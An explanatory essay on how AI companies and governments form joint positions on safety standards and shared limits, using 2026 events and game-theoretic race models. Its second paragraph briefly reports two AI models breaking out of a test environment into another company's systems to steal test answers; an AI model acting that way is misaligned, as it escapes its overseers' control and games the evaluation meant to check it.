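# Common positions among AI developers and governments on safety standards and shared limits

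## What is a common position on AI safety, and who bargains over it?

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a short public statement about the speed of AI development. They thought AI might soon automate AI research and so accelerate its own progress, and they wrote that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down if needed. They did not call for an immediate slowdown, according to the full text reprinted in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

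A common position on AI safety is a demand, an offer or a refusal that several AI companies or governments put forward together. They have to bargain over it because a company may accept a restriction only if its rivals do, and a government only if other governments do. Each has to learn what the others would accept and find a reason to trust them. AI safety here broadly means keeping AI models from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the models act against their developers' intentions. A week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed a case of the second kind, in which two of its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

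### Demands, offers and refusals

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is closer to a joint offer than to a joint demand addressed to a government, which is what "Pacing the Frontier" was. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the accord with President Trump. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the companies agreed to put internal controls on their models, have an internal team and an external auditor check those controls, and set up a board committee to receive the reports. These steps are voluntary, though the text leaves open the possibility of making them law.

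In the summer of 2026, technology companies jointly opposed early restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines. On 24 July a group of them published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter urging the US government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". By early August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it.

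The same companies turn up in different combinations on the three documents:

| Company | Open-weights letter (refusal) | "Pacing the Frontier" (demand) | White House accord (offer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | signed | company endorsed, staff signed | signed |
| Anthropic | did not sign | company endorsed, staff signed | signed |
| Google | signed | staff signed | signed |
| Meta | signed | staff signed | signed |
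| Nvidia | signed | no company endorsement | signed |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | signed | no company endorsement | signed |

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on pacing but disagreed on open weights within a single week. Their disagreement was narrower than it looked. In its reply to the letter, Anthropic denied ever seeking a ban on open-weight models and accepted that they widen access and strengthen competition. It disputed the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. It wanted mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to settle such questions. The phrase "the industry's position" is usually misleading because positions vary by company and issue.

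### Three bargaining tables

Developers bargain with one another and with governments, and governments bargain among themselves. In all three kinds of bargaining, the companies that matter most are the frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability.

The main developers negotiating with one another in late 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) described their plan for a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its own members. They are modelling it on the American body that oversees brokers and investment firms. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three intend to launch it without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Developers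 know their own models best and can move quickly, but they have no power over a company that does not join, and competition law restricts what rivals may agree to.

A government does have that power, so developers also bargain with governments, above all the US government. On 4 August 2026 the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to discuss rules for frontier models. Smaller AI companies were unhappy that the rulebook stayed private, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Their complaint points to a standing weakness of these talks, which is that the firms included can shape rules that also bind the firms left out. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calling Anthropic's proposals for regulation "regulatory capture". He argued that large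 developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but the makers of small custom models cannot.

The United States and China are the main parties to negotiations between governments. In September 2026 they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to statements from both sides quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Other governments are pressing for more. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the call. Developers are not parties to these negotiations, but the negotiations affect what developers will accept at home, because an American company that agrees to a domestic restriction has to consider Chinese competitors who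 are not bound by it. Anthropic wrote that even safety testing would have to be global, with the Chinese Communist Party's agreement, to be effective.

Chipmakers belong in the bargaining because advanced AI needs their chips and their interests differ from their customers'. As Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) explains, Anthropic and OpenAI earn money by selling access to models that only they hold, while Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs chips. A limit on how much computing power developers may use would therefore reduce Nvidia's sales as well as restrict its customers. Anthropic wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips to China. Business models don't fully predict a company's position, though. Google and OpenAI sell mostly closed models, but both signed the open-weights letter.

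Open-weight developers, such as Meta, the French company Mistral and several Chinese firms, have a different reason to be wary of common rules. Once they release a model, they cannot withdraw it or monitor how people use it. A rule requiring developers to monitor users or switch off faulty models would add to the expenses of companies that sell closed models, but it may in effect prohibit open-weight releases.

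Company staff are the least formal party. They can embarrass an employer or leave it, and frontier developers depend on a small pool of researchers. A copy of the first day's signatures to "Pacing the Frontier" contains 533 names or anonymous entries from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The signatories were a minority of staff, but they included many of the most senior researchers. A rough count that thezvi quoted, based on LinkedIn staff totals, put them at about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's. The effort did not come only from staff, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording. At Meta, staff and management differed. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* notes that the chief scientist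 signed on the same day that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, complained that rival developers' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

### Safety standards and shared limits

A safety standard is an agreed way of testing, securing, auditing or reporting on AI models. A shared limit is an agreed cap on what the parties build or how fast they build it. A limit applies even to a developer that meets every standard, which could otherwise train the most powerful model it can afford. Much of the 2026 debate is about pacing, which means slowing capability progress, without stopping development, so that safety work keeps up. Pacing requires limits of some kind.

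Proposals often combine standards and limits. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access like an employee's. He paired these standards with a limit, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. On the same day Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans. Under their proposal, developers would have to meet a standard, by proving their safeguards, before crossing each threshold. A compulsory safety test can also act as a limit if nobody knows how to pass it, even though it sets no explicit ceiling.

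The distinction still matters in bargaining, because a party willing to compromise on standards may refuse to compromise on limits. The White House accord contains only standards. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that on the day of the signing Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology.

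### Three games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives an exact way to describe the difference. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language models advise in high-stakes conflicts, matches standard-setting to the game called the battle of the sexes, the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt, and capability races to the prisoner's dilemma. In the tables below, developer A chooses a row and developer B chooses a column. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better. A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither developer could do better by changing only its own choice.

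The battle of the sexes is a game named after a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different activities. Two developers are in a similar position if both want one common safety test but each prefers the test it already uses.

| | B uses A's test | B uses B's test |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's test** | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses B's test** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

Both outcomes in which the developers use the same test are equilibria. The developers disagree about which test to pick, but once they have picked one, no developer gains by leaving, so the agreement needs little enforcement. The debate over who should check frontier models is somewhat similar. Amodei has suggested an agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with power to halt a dangerous release, while Hassabis wants a body that reviews models before launch. The accord similarly commits its signatories to external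 auditors but does not settle who picks them or what standards they apply.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Here the stag represents a burdensome safety practice, such as a long outside inspection before each release. Developers benefit if they all adopt it, because an accident at one company damages trust in all of them. A developer that adopts it alone delays its own releases and can still be harmed by its rival's accidents.

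| | B adopts | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A skips** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Again there are two equilibria, but this time both developers prefer the same one, and the obstacle is each developer's doubt that the other will adopt. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will adopt. A's expected payoff is 4*p* from adopting and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, from skipping. Adopting is better only if 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, which means *p* must be above two-thirds. With these payoffs, a developer that thinks its rival more likely than not to adopt may still sensibly skip, but credible assurance that the rival will adopt is enough to change its decision.

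In the prisoner's dilemma, assurance achieves nothing. The choice is now between observing a shared limit and racing past it.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If *p* is the probability that B holds back, A gets 2*p* + 1 by holding back and 2*p* + 2 by racing. Racing is better by one point whatever *p* is, so both developers race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) identifies this structure in the July statement, since everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows down alone risks defeat. To avoid this outcome, the parties have to change the payoffs, for instance with penalties, or face the same choice repeatedly, so that a party that cheats loses the others' cooperation later.

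Which table fits a dispute depends on how the parties rank the outcomes, and their rankings differ. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If a developer comes to believe that winning the race could end in disaster for the winner too, the 4 for racing alone may fall below 3, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Trump, by contrast, said of cooperating with China, "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" A leader who takes that view may prefer a race to mutual restraint, in which case an agreement has no dilemma to solve. Cobben and colleagues found that strategic risks from a large catalogue each fitted three games on average. That figure is inflated because they told the language model sorting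 the risks to be generous, but the ambiguity is real.

### Defection, free riding and hold-outs

Defection means breaking or leaving an agreement, openly or in secret, to gain an advantage over those who keep it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects while the other cooperates raises their own payoff from 3 to 4. Free riding means benefiting from other parties' restraint or safety spending without sharing the burden, and a party can do it without breaking a promise. A hold-out is a party that refuses to join an agreement, either to get better terms or to free ride.

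People also use "holdout" more loosely. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the "most prominent holdout" from the open-weights letter. Anthropic was asking for mandatory testing instead, and it had no restraint to exploit because the letter imposed none on its signatories. By contrast, a developer that stayed outside a limit on training would be free to overtake competitors that observed it.

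If there are six developers, five may reach an agreement without the sixth, which can then gain from their restraint. The more of its rivals sign, the more it stands to gain by staying out. A two-player payoff table cannot show this incentive, because if one of two parties refuses, there is no agreement left to benefit from.

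## Why would a developer that favours limits refuse to slow down alone?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was hard to get an "enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the exchange to introduce the puzzle of why slowing down together is so difficult if each company would prefer it. Neither man was offering to pause alone. Formal models of AI races can explain that reluctance without assuming that anyone is insincere or reckless, and they give conditions under which it would disappear.

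### Races with a single choice

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

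Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that slightly reduces its precautions becomes slightly more likely to win, but if it would have won anyway, it has made its own AI more dangerous for no benefit. This drawback matters less when there are many teams, because each is less likely to have won anyway. The benefit and the drawback balance at a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams. If that figure is above 1, teams choose complete safety. With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams choose a safety level of one-half and the chance of disaster is 50%, while five teams choose one-fifth and the chance is 80%. In the two-team case, halving the enmity removes the danger entirely.

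Knowledge about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With maximum enmity and μ = 2, two teams that know nothing about capabilities choose complete safety. If each knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is one in three, and if both capabilities are public, it is five in twelve. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. Extra teams usually add danger too, but having more teams can be safer when each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

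Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that the harm from knowing a rival's capability depends on how much luck the race involves. They modelled two states rather than several companies, and allowed the weaker one to win sometimes. Learning a rival's capability can calm a race if the two are far apart, but intensify it if they are close. When a tiny lead almost guarantees victory, the danger from close races outweighs this calming effect, so public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge. When luck matters more, public knowledge is safer. One of their examples is the missile race of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and the United States built quickly in response. By the time the United States learned of its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and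 the Soviet Union had 4.

So a developer that reveals its progress to reassure its rivals may alarm them instead. But these models leave out conditional restraint, which matters for bargaining and is what Hassabis and Amodei were talking about. Each competitor in the models chooses its level of safety once, and can't slow down, watch what a rival does and speed up again.

### A race in which firms can respond

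In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh analysed a race between two firms that can respond to each other. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm that races for one unit of time gains one unit of capability. The safety threshold, which is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1.

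A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. It can then happen at any moment, and the risk either stays constant or grows as the leader moves further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately, because a model that is already above the threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up. Since only the leader's position matters, a firm that is behind doesn't improve safety by slowing down, and neither does a firm that is level with a rival that keeps racing.

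Each firm cares only about profit. Its profit at any moment is exp(α*A* − β*B*), where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's. α measures how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together. With α = 2 and β = 1, an advance of 0.1 by one firm raises its own profit by about 22% and cuts its rival's by about 10%. If both advance by 0.1, both profits rise by about 11%. The higher the discount rate *r*, the less a firm values future profit.

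Racing firms keep moving further from the threshold, so the risk they face may keep changing. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this risk with the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual, changing risk. If *R* is the value of mutual racing per unit of current profit, the effective hazard equals 1/*R* − (*r* − α + β). At a constant hazard of 0.9, a firm would have a 41% chance of avoiding disaster for one unit of time.

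### Three ranges of risk

Pacing in this model means moving at speed *g*, exactly along the threshold, which carries no risk. The main theorem compares joint pacing with universal racing. It uses a demanding kind of equilibrium, in which each firm's speed depends only on the current capabilities and the threshold, and neither firm could gain by changing its plan alone from any position they might reach. The result depends on two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0:

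| Effective hazard | Is universal racing an equilibrium? | Is joint pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | yes | no |
| From 0.5 to 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Above 1.0 | no | yes |

When both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), so they prefer joint pacing only if the hazard is greater than that. A leader deciding alone, against a rival that will race regardless, can't change the damage from its rival's progress. Racing instead of pacing then adds (1 − *g*)α to the growth of the leader's profit, so the hazard must pass a higher cutoff before the leader will slow down alone. The gap between the two cutoffs is (1 − *g*)β, and it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other.

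Below 0.5, each firm earns more when both race than when both pace, so the firms have no reason to sign a pacing agreement, although the public might badly want one. The theorem rules out permanent joint pacing in this range, but to rule out every form of partial restraint, Fudenberg and Koh have to assume that the firms are impatient. With these values of α and β, the discount rate and the effective hazard must add up to more than 5 before racing is the only possible outcome for firms that start level on the threshold.

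Their example of a lone slowdown comes from the middle range, with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. One firm is exactly on the threshold and leads its rival by 0.1. If it slows to the speed of safety while its rival keeps racing, the rival draws level after 0.2 units of time, and then both race. The leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit rate by slowing first, compared with 0.3448 by racing immediately. Slowing is slightly worse for the leader, by about 1.5%, because it gives up its lead for a short period of safety.

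Now suppose the rival also starts pacing once it has caught up. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, the same slowdown then has a value of about 0.370, well above the value of racing. The leader does the same thing at first in both cases, but its rival behaves differently afterwards. A developer can therefore sincerely favour limits and still refuse to go first, because it doesn't expect the others to follow.

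Above 1.0, a leader gains by pacing for a while even against a rival that never slows down, so universal racing is no longer an equilibrium. But if the leading firm starts far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up means giving up too much growth and facing too much danger in the meantime. The firms then keep racing, even under the strategies that would have kept them pacing from a safer start. A limit that developers would have accepted early may therefore no longer be in their interest later.

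### From one equilibrium to the other

The middle range also shows how the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt fit together. Imagine that each firm had to commit itself forever, at the outset, either to pacing or to racing. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the same values for everything else, the firms' payoffs would be:

| | B always paces | B always races |
|---|---|---|
| **A always paces** | 0.400, 0.400 | 0.256, 0.417 |
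| **A always races** | 0.417, 0.256 | 0.345, 0.345 |

This table is not in the paper, but it follows from the paper's profit formula, and it is a prisoner's dilemma. Once the firms can see and respond to each other, however, each can pace on condition that the other does. Breaking away no longer earns 0.417, because the rival responds, and the situation becomes much more like a stag hunt. The forum essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* criticises the common assumption that the race is one. That criticism is fair in this range of the model, as long as rivals can see each other's progress.

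A joint position could then move firms from racing to pacing, even if their profits, their impatience and the danger all stay the same. If several developers announce that they will pace as long as the others do, each may come to expect its rivals to pace. If they all expect this, pacing becomes the most profitable choice for each of them. This is an inference, because Fudenberg and Koh don't model announcements or explain how firms settle on one equilibrium rather than the other. It also applies only in the middle range, because below 0.5, developers that had called for pacing would still make more money by racing.

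*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that fear their rival may never stop. Stopping is permanent in the model, and the danger is high enough that each firm would stop if it knew the other would. When firms have little trust that their rival is willing to stop, every equilibrium still ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. At high trust, two firms that are both willing to stop are unlikely to race forever. A joint position could therefore matter a great deal if it raised trust, but it would not change the race if nobody believed it.

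Some researchers are more hopeful about going first. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn found that if one company can convincingly commit itself to safer and slower development, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less encouraging, modelling three companies that divide their computing power between serving customers, capability research and safety research. When one company alone adopts the research share that would be best for all three, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and much of the danger remains. Gan adds that under other ways of dividing the commercial prize, rivals' reactions may not reinforce restraint at all. A developer that commits to slowing down alone therefore can't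 be sure how its rivals will react, even if they believe it.

### Safety progress, danger and patience

Fudenberg and Koh show that faster safety progress favours pacing. Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.4, with α = 2 and β = 1 as before. If safety advances at half the maximum development speed, 0.4 is below both cutoffs and permanent pacing is impossible. If safety advances at three-quarters of that speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and joint pacing becomes an equilibrium. At nine-tenths, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and universal racing is no longer an equilibrium. The faster safety advances, the less growth a firm gives up by keeping to the threshold. Safety research may therefore make a shared limit easier to agree on, as well as reducing danger directly.

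If the risk is zero at the threshold and rises steadily with distance from it, fast safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because it keeps racing firms closer to the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing still becomes easier to sustain overall, but for some levels of risk, racing remains an equilibrium however close safety progress comes to the maximum speed.

More danger at any given distance also favours pacing, since a disaster would destroy the firm's own future profits. Not all theorists accept that danger restrains a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, in which the winner gains a large advantage and any catastrophe hits everyone. Players in this race deploy early however large the catastrophe would be, possibly because a player that holds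 back while a rival deploys anyway is still exposed to the catastrophe and loses the advantage. The disagreement is partly about whether rivals can respond to restraint. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a rival can respond to a slowdown by slowing down too, so the size of the danger still affects the choice.

There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice moved a player forward by 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it added to that player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Raising it from 60% to 90% didn't significantly change how often people chose the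 unsafe option, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either.

Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their rival had done so on the previous move. They also tended to play less safely when behind, but this result was weaker, and its statistical significance depended on whether the analysis accounted for each player's first choice. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned comparisons had found nothing, so the patterns need a fresh test. A short game is also weak evidence about how companies behave. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that a warning about danger will slow a developer that sees its rivals speeding up.

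Patience also gives a firm more reason to favour pacing if the danger grows as the race goes on, because a patient firm puts less weight on early profits and more on the later years, when the frontier would be furthest above the threshold. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, patience makes no difference to the cutoffs or to the effective hazard. A plausible inference is that a developer under pressure to show quick returns will be harder to bring into an agreement than one whose investors can wait, even if the two see the same danger.

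### The threat of a future race

A player using a trigger strategy cooperates until someone defects, then stops cooperating. Fudenberg and Koh examine the harshest form, the grim trigger. Under it, both firms pace until either one races, and then both race forever.

The payoffs in the table above show why this can work. A firm that broke away from joint pacing would get 0.417 instead of 0.400 if its rival never reacted, a gain of about 4%. If the rival responds at once by racing, the firm gets 0.345, a loss of about 14%. The risk of that loss therefore outweighs the possible gain, provided that the rival notices quickly, because a delay gives the defector time to build a lead that it then keeps.

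The threat must also be credible. Once its rival stops pacing, a firm will race only if racing is in its own interest. In the middle range it is, because racing is the best response to a rival that always races. Fudenberg and Koh prove a general version of this result for many kinds of profit function, provided the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α, where α is now the smallest proportional gain from a firm's own progress. Under that condition, the grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing exactly when neither firm would prefer mutual racing at any point. When the hazard is so high that universal racing is not an equilibrium, the threat to race forever is no longer credible, but the firms don't need it because pacing is an equilibrium without it.

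A rule this harsh would be risky in practice. In the main model, firms observe each other perfectly, so they never punish by mistake. A real developer might mistake a rival's new AI system for a breach and start a permanent race. Real agreements would probably need a milder response, such as a temporary return to racing, which would also deter less. These are inferences, since the model doesn't include false alarms.

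Cooperation between firms doesn't always make development safe, either. When the hazard is constant and in the middle range, and the discount rate and the hazard together are smaller than α, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the two firms take turns at risky development above the threshold. Both firms prefer this to pacing. Firms left to design their own agreement might choose something like it, and people outside the firms would bear part of the risk.

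### Relaxing the assumptions

More than two companies are competing in the real race, which probably gives each a stronger incentive to race. In Gan's model, adding companies makes each of them race harder if the total danger at a given research effort stays the same. If each company adds its own fixed danger, each may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

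In Gan's model, three racing companies take AI from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on research effort would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results illustrate a mechanism and are not predictions. When Gan assumed a period of less than about 13 months, the model could no longer reproduce the assumed racing speed.

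A larger group also makes trust harder. Suppose a developer has five rivals and thinks each has an independent 90% chance of keeping an agreement. The chance that all five keep it is then 59%. If a single defector would spoil the benefit, that is less than the two-thirds needed in the stag hunt described earlier. However, Fudenberg and Koh note that one of their results in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms. If everyone can see everyone else stop, and all are known to be rational, the race still ends at a definite point.

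The model also leaves out newcomers. Only the leader's position creates danger, so a newcomer doesn't reduce safety while it is behind, but it may keep racing after it reaches the frontier. Firms that expected this would have less reason to pace, because their restraint would improve safety only temporarily, like that of the lone leader in the example. The prospect of newcomers should therefore encourage racing, unless they have to accept the same limits or can't obtain enough chips to catch up. This is also an inference, although it resembles the low-trust case in *Racing to Ruin*, where firms fear a rival that will never stop.

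Fudenberg and Koh also treat safety progress as fixed, whatever the firms spend on it. Without that assumption, pacing could become more or less attractive. It becomes more attractive if slowing down frees researchers and computing power for safety work, because safety then advances faster. But a slowdown could hold safety back if safety researchers need the newest models to study, or the profits from those models to fund their work. Each developer is also tempted to free ride, because the threshold rises for everyone regardless of who paid for the safety work.

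In Gan's model, safety knowledge grows with research, but more computing power for that research is a poor substitute for more time. If every company had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, but remained free to race, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, a far smaller reduction than the common rule achieves.

The model assumes that a disaster ends both firms' profits, so each has a strong selfish reason to want the other to be careful. In an older model, *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls only on the developer that ignores safety. Slowing down alone should be more attractive there, because it protects the developer, which might even benefit from a rival's accident. If a disaster instead mainly hurt the public and left the developers in business, they would have less to lose and would race at levels of danger that would otherwise make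 them pace. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they cared about harm to society as well as their own profits.

Finally, the model assumes that both firms know how large the danger is and agree about it. Real developers neither know nor agree, and at Meta even the chief scientist and the chief executive seemed to differ. With cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0, suppose that one developer puts the effective hazard at 0.9 and another puts it at 0.3. The worried developer would pace if its rival did. The unworried one thinks both would earn more by racing, so it would refuse to join, or join and leave when that suited it. Because the leader's position determines the danger, one sceptical developer at the frontier is enough to defeat the arrangement. Reassuring that developer about its rivals' intentions would not help, because it isn't refusing out of distrust.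 It would pace only if it saw evidence that the danger is greater than it thinks, or faced a penalty large enough to make racing unprofitable.

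## Does a common position make agreement easier or harder?

Developers that want the same limit still have to agree on what to ask for, and a larger group may be willing to ask for less. A common position can make agreement easier by reducing the number of separate negotiations and building domestic support. It can also make agreement harder by giving the most reluctant member a veto or committing everyone to a demand that no member is free to soften. The effect depends largely on who has to consent and whom the resulting rule covers.

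### Support at home

A government that wants one safety standard from six developers could negotiate with each separately, but each developer's answer will depend on what the other five accept. If the six make a single offer, the government has one negotiation instead of six. This saves effort only if the developers can settle their differences first; otherwise the hard bargaining still takes place, but among the developers, where the government can't see it.

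Governments also have to satisfy people at home. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with foreign counterparts at one table and with legislators, agencies and interest groups at another. A government's win-set is all the international deals it could get accepted at home. Acceptance may require a formal vote, such as the two-thirds majority a treaty needs in the US Senate, or only the cooperation of an industry. Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely.

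Putnam's main case is the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany promised an economic stimulus worth 1% of national output, Japan promised to try for 7% growth, and the United States promised to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted what the other governments were demanding but couldn't win the argument alone. American negotiators occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder. The summit enabled these minorities to prevail, and all three governments carried out almost everything they had promised.

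Developers could act like one of those minorities. When OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", they made it easier for a US president to defend an international pacing agreement at home. The open-weights letter makes it harder to defend any deal that would restrict open models.

Domestic support also reduces what Putnam calls involuntary defection, in which a negotiator makes a promise in good faith and then can't get it accepted at home. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule known as the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to ratify the change. A partner who fears this will ask for more in return, so accurate information about what is feasible is valuable. Before the Bonn summit, President Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to see the German chancellor and help convince him that freeing oil prices immediately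 was politically impossible but freeing them by 1981 was possible.

If several rival developers with different models and customers all tell a government that outside auditors could inspect a training run within a month, the government learns more than it would from one company, which might be describing an inspection that only it could pass. The developers could also agree to exaggerate how hard inspections are, so the government would still want evidence.

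Domestic unity can make international agreement harder, though. Putnam imagines constituents voting on two possible deals, A and B, each against no deal. If 45% would accept only A, 45% only B and 10% either, each deal would pass with 55%. If 90% would accept only A and 10% either, A would pass unanimously and B would get just 10%. The more united country's negotiator has fewer deals to choose from. By the same logic, an industry that unites behind one standard may make it harder for its government to accept any other.

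*The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) draws on new archival research to challenge the theory. In its simplest form, the theory also assumes that negotiators want only a deal their constituents will accept. That is doubtful for presidents, and perhaps more so for chief executives with strong views of their own about AI.

### The advantage of having no choice

A small win-set makes a deal less likely, but it may also make the deal better for the side that has it. Suppose two governments are negotiating how many days a developer must wait before using a new model to build the next one. The first could get any wait of at least 40 days accepted at home, and the second any wait of up to 90, so they can settle anywhere from 40 to 90. If the second government's legislature then refuses to accept more than 60, the range shrinks to between 40 and 60, which helps the second government because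 it prefers short waits. If the legislature refuses to accept more than 30, no deal is possible.

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) explained why parties create such constraints on purpose. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price is more than $16,000, and shows the seller the contract. A price of $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

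Union leaders may do something similar before wage talks. If they want $2 an hour and expect an offer of $1.60, they can persuade their members that only incompetent negotiators would fail to get close to $2. They then can't accept much less even if they want to, and the employer faces a strike that the leaders can no longer prevent.

A published joint demand could bind developers in much the same way. A company that softened it would lose credibility with its partners, and the group's representative could truthfully say that changing a clause would require consulting every member again. Schelling describes a buyer's agent in a similar position, whose board has set a maximum price and can't meet again for several months. He also observed that when unions pool their strike funds, each has less reason to avoid a strike. Developers that agreed to share the legal costs of resisting a regulation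 would probably be less willing to compromise too.

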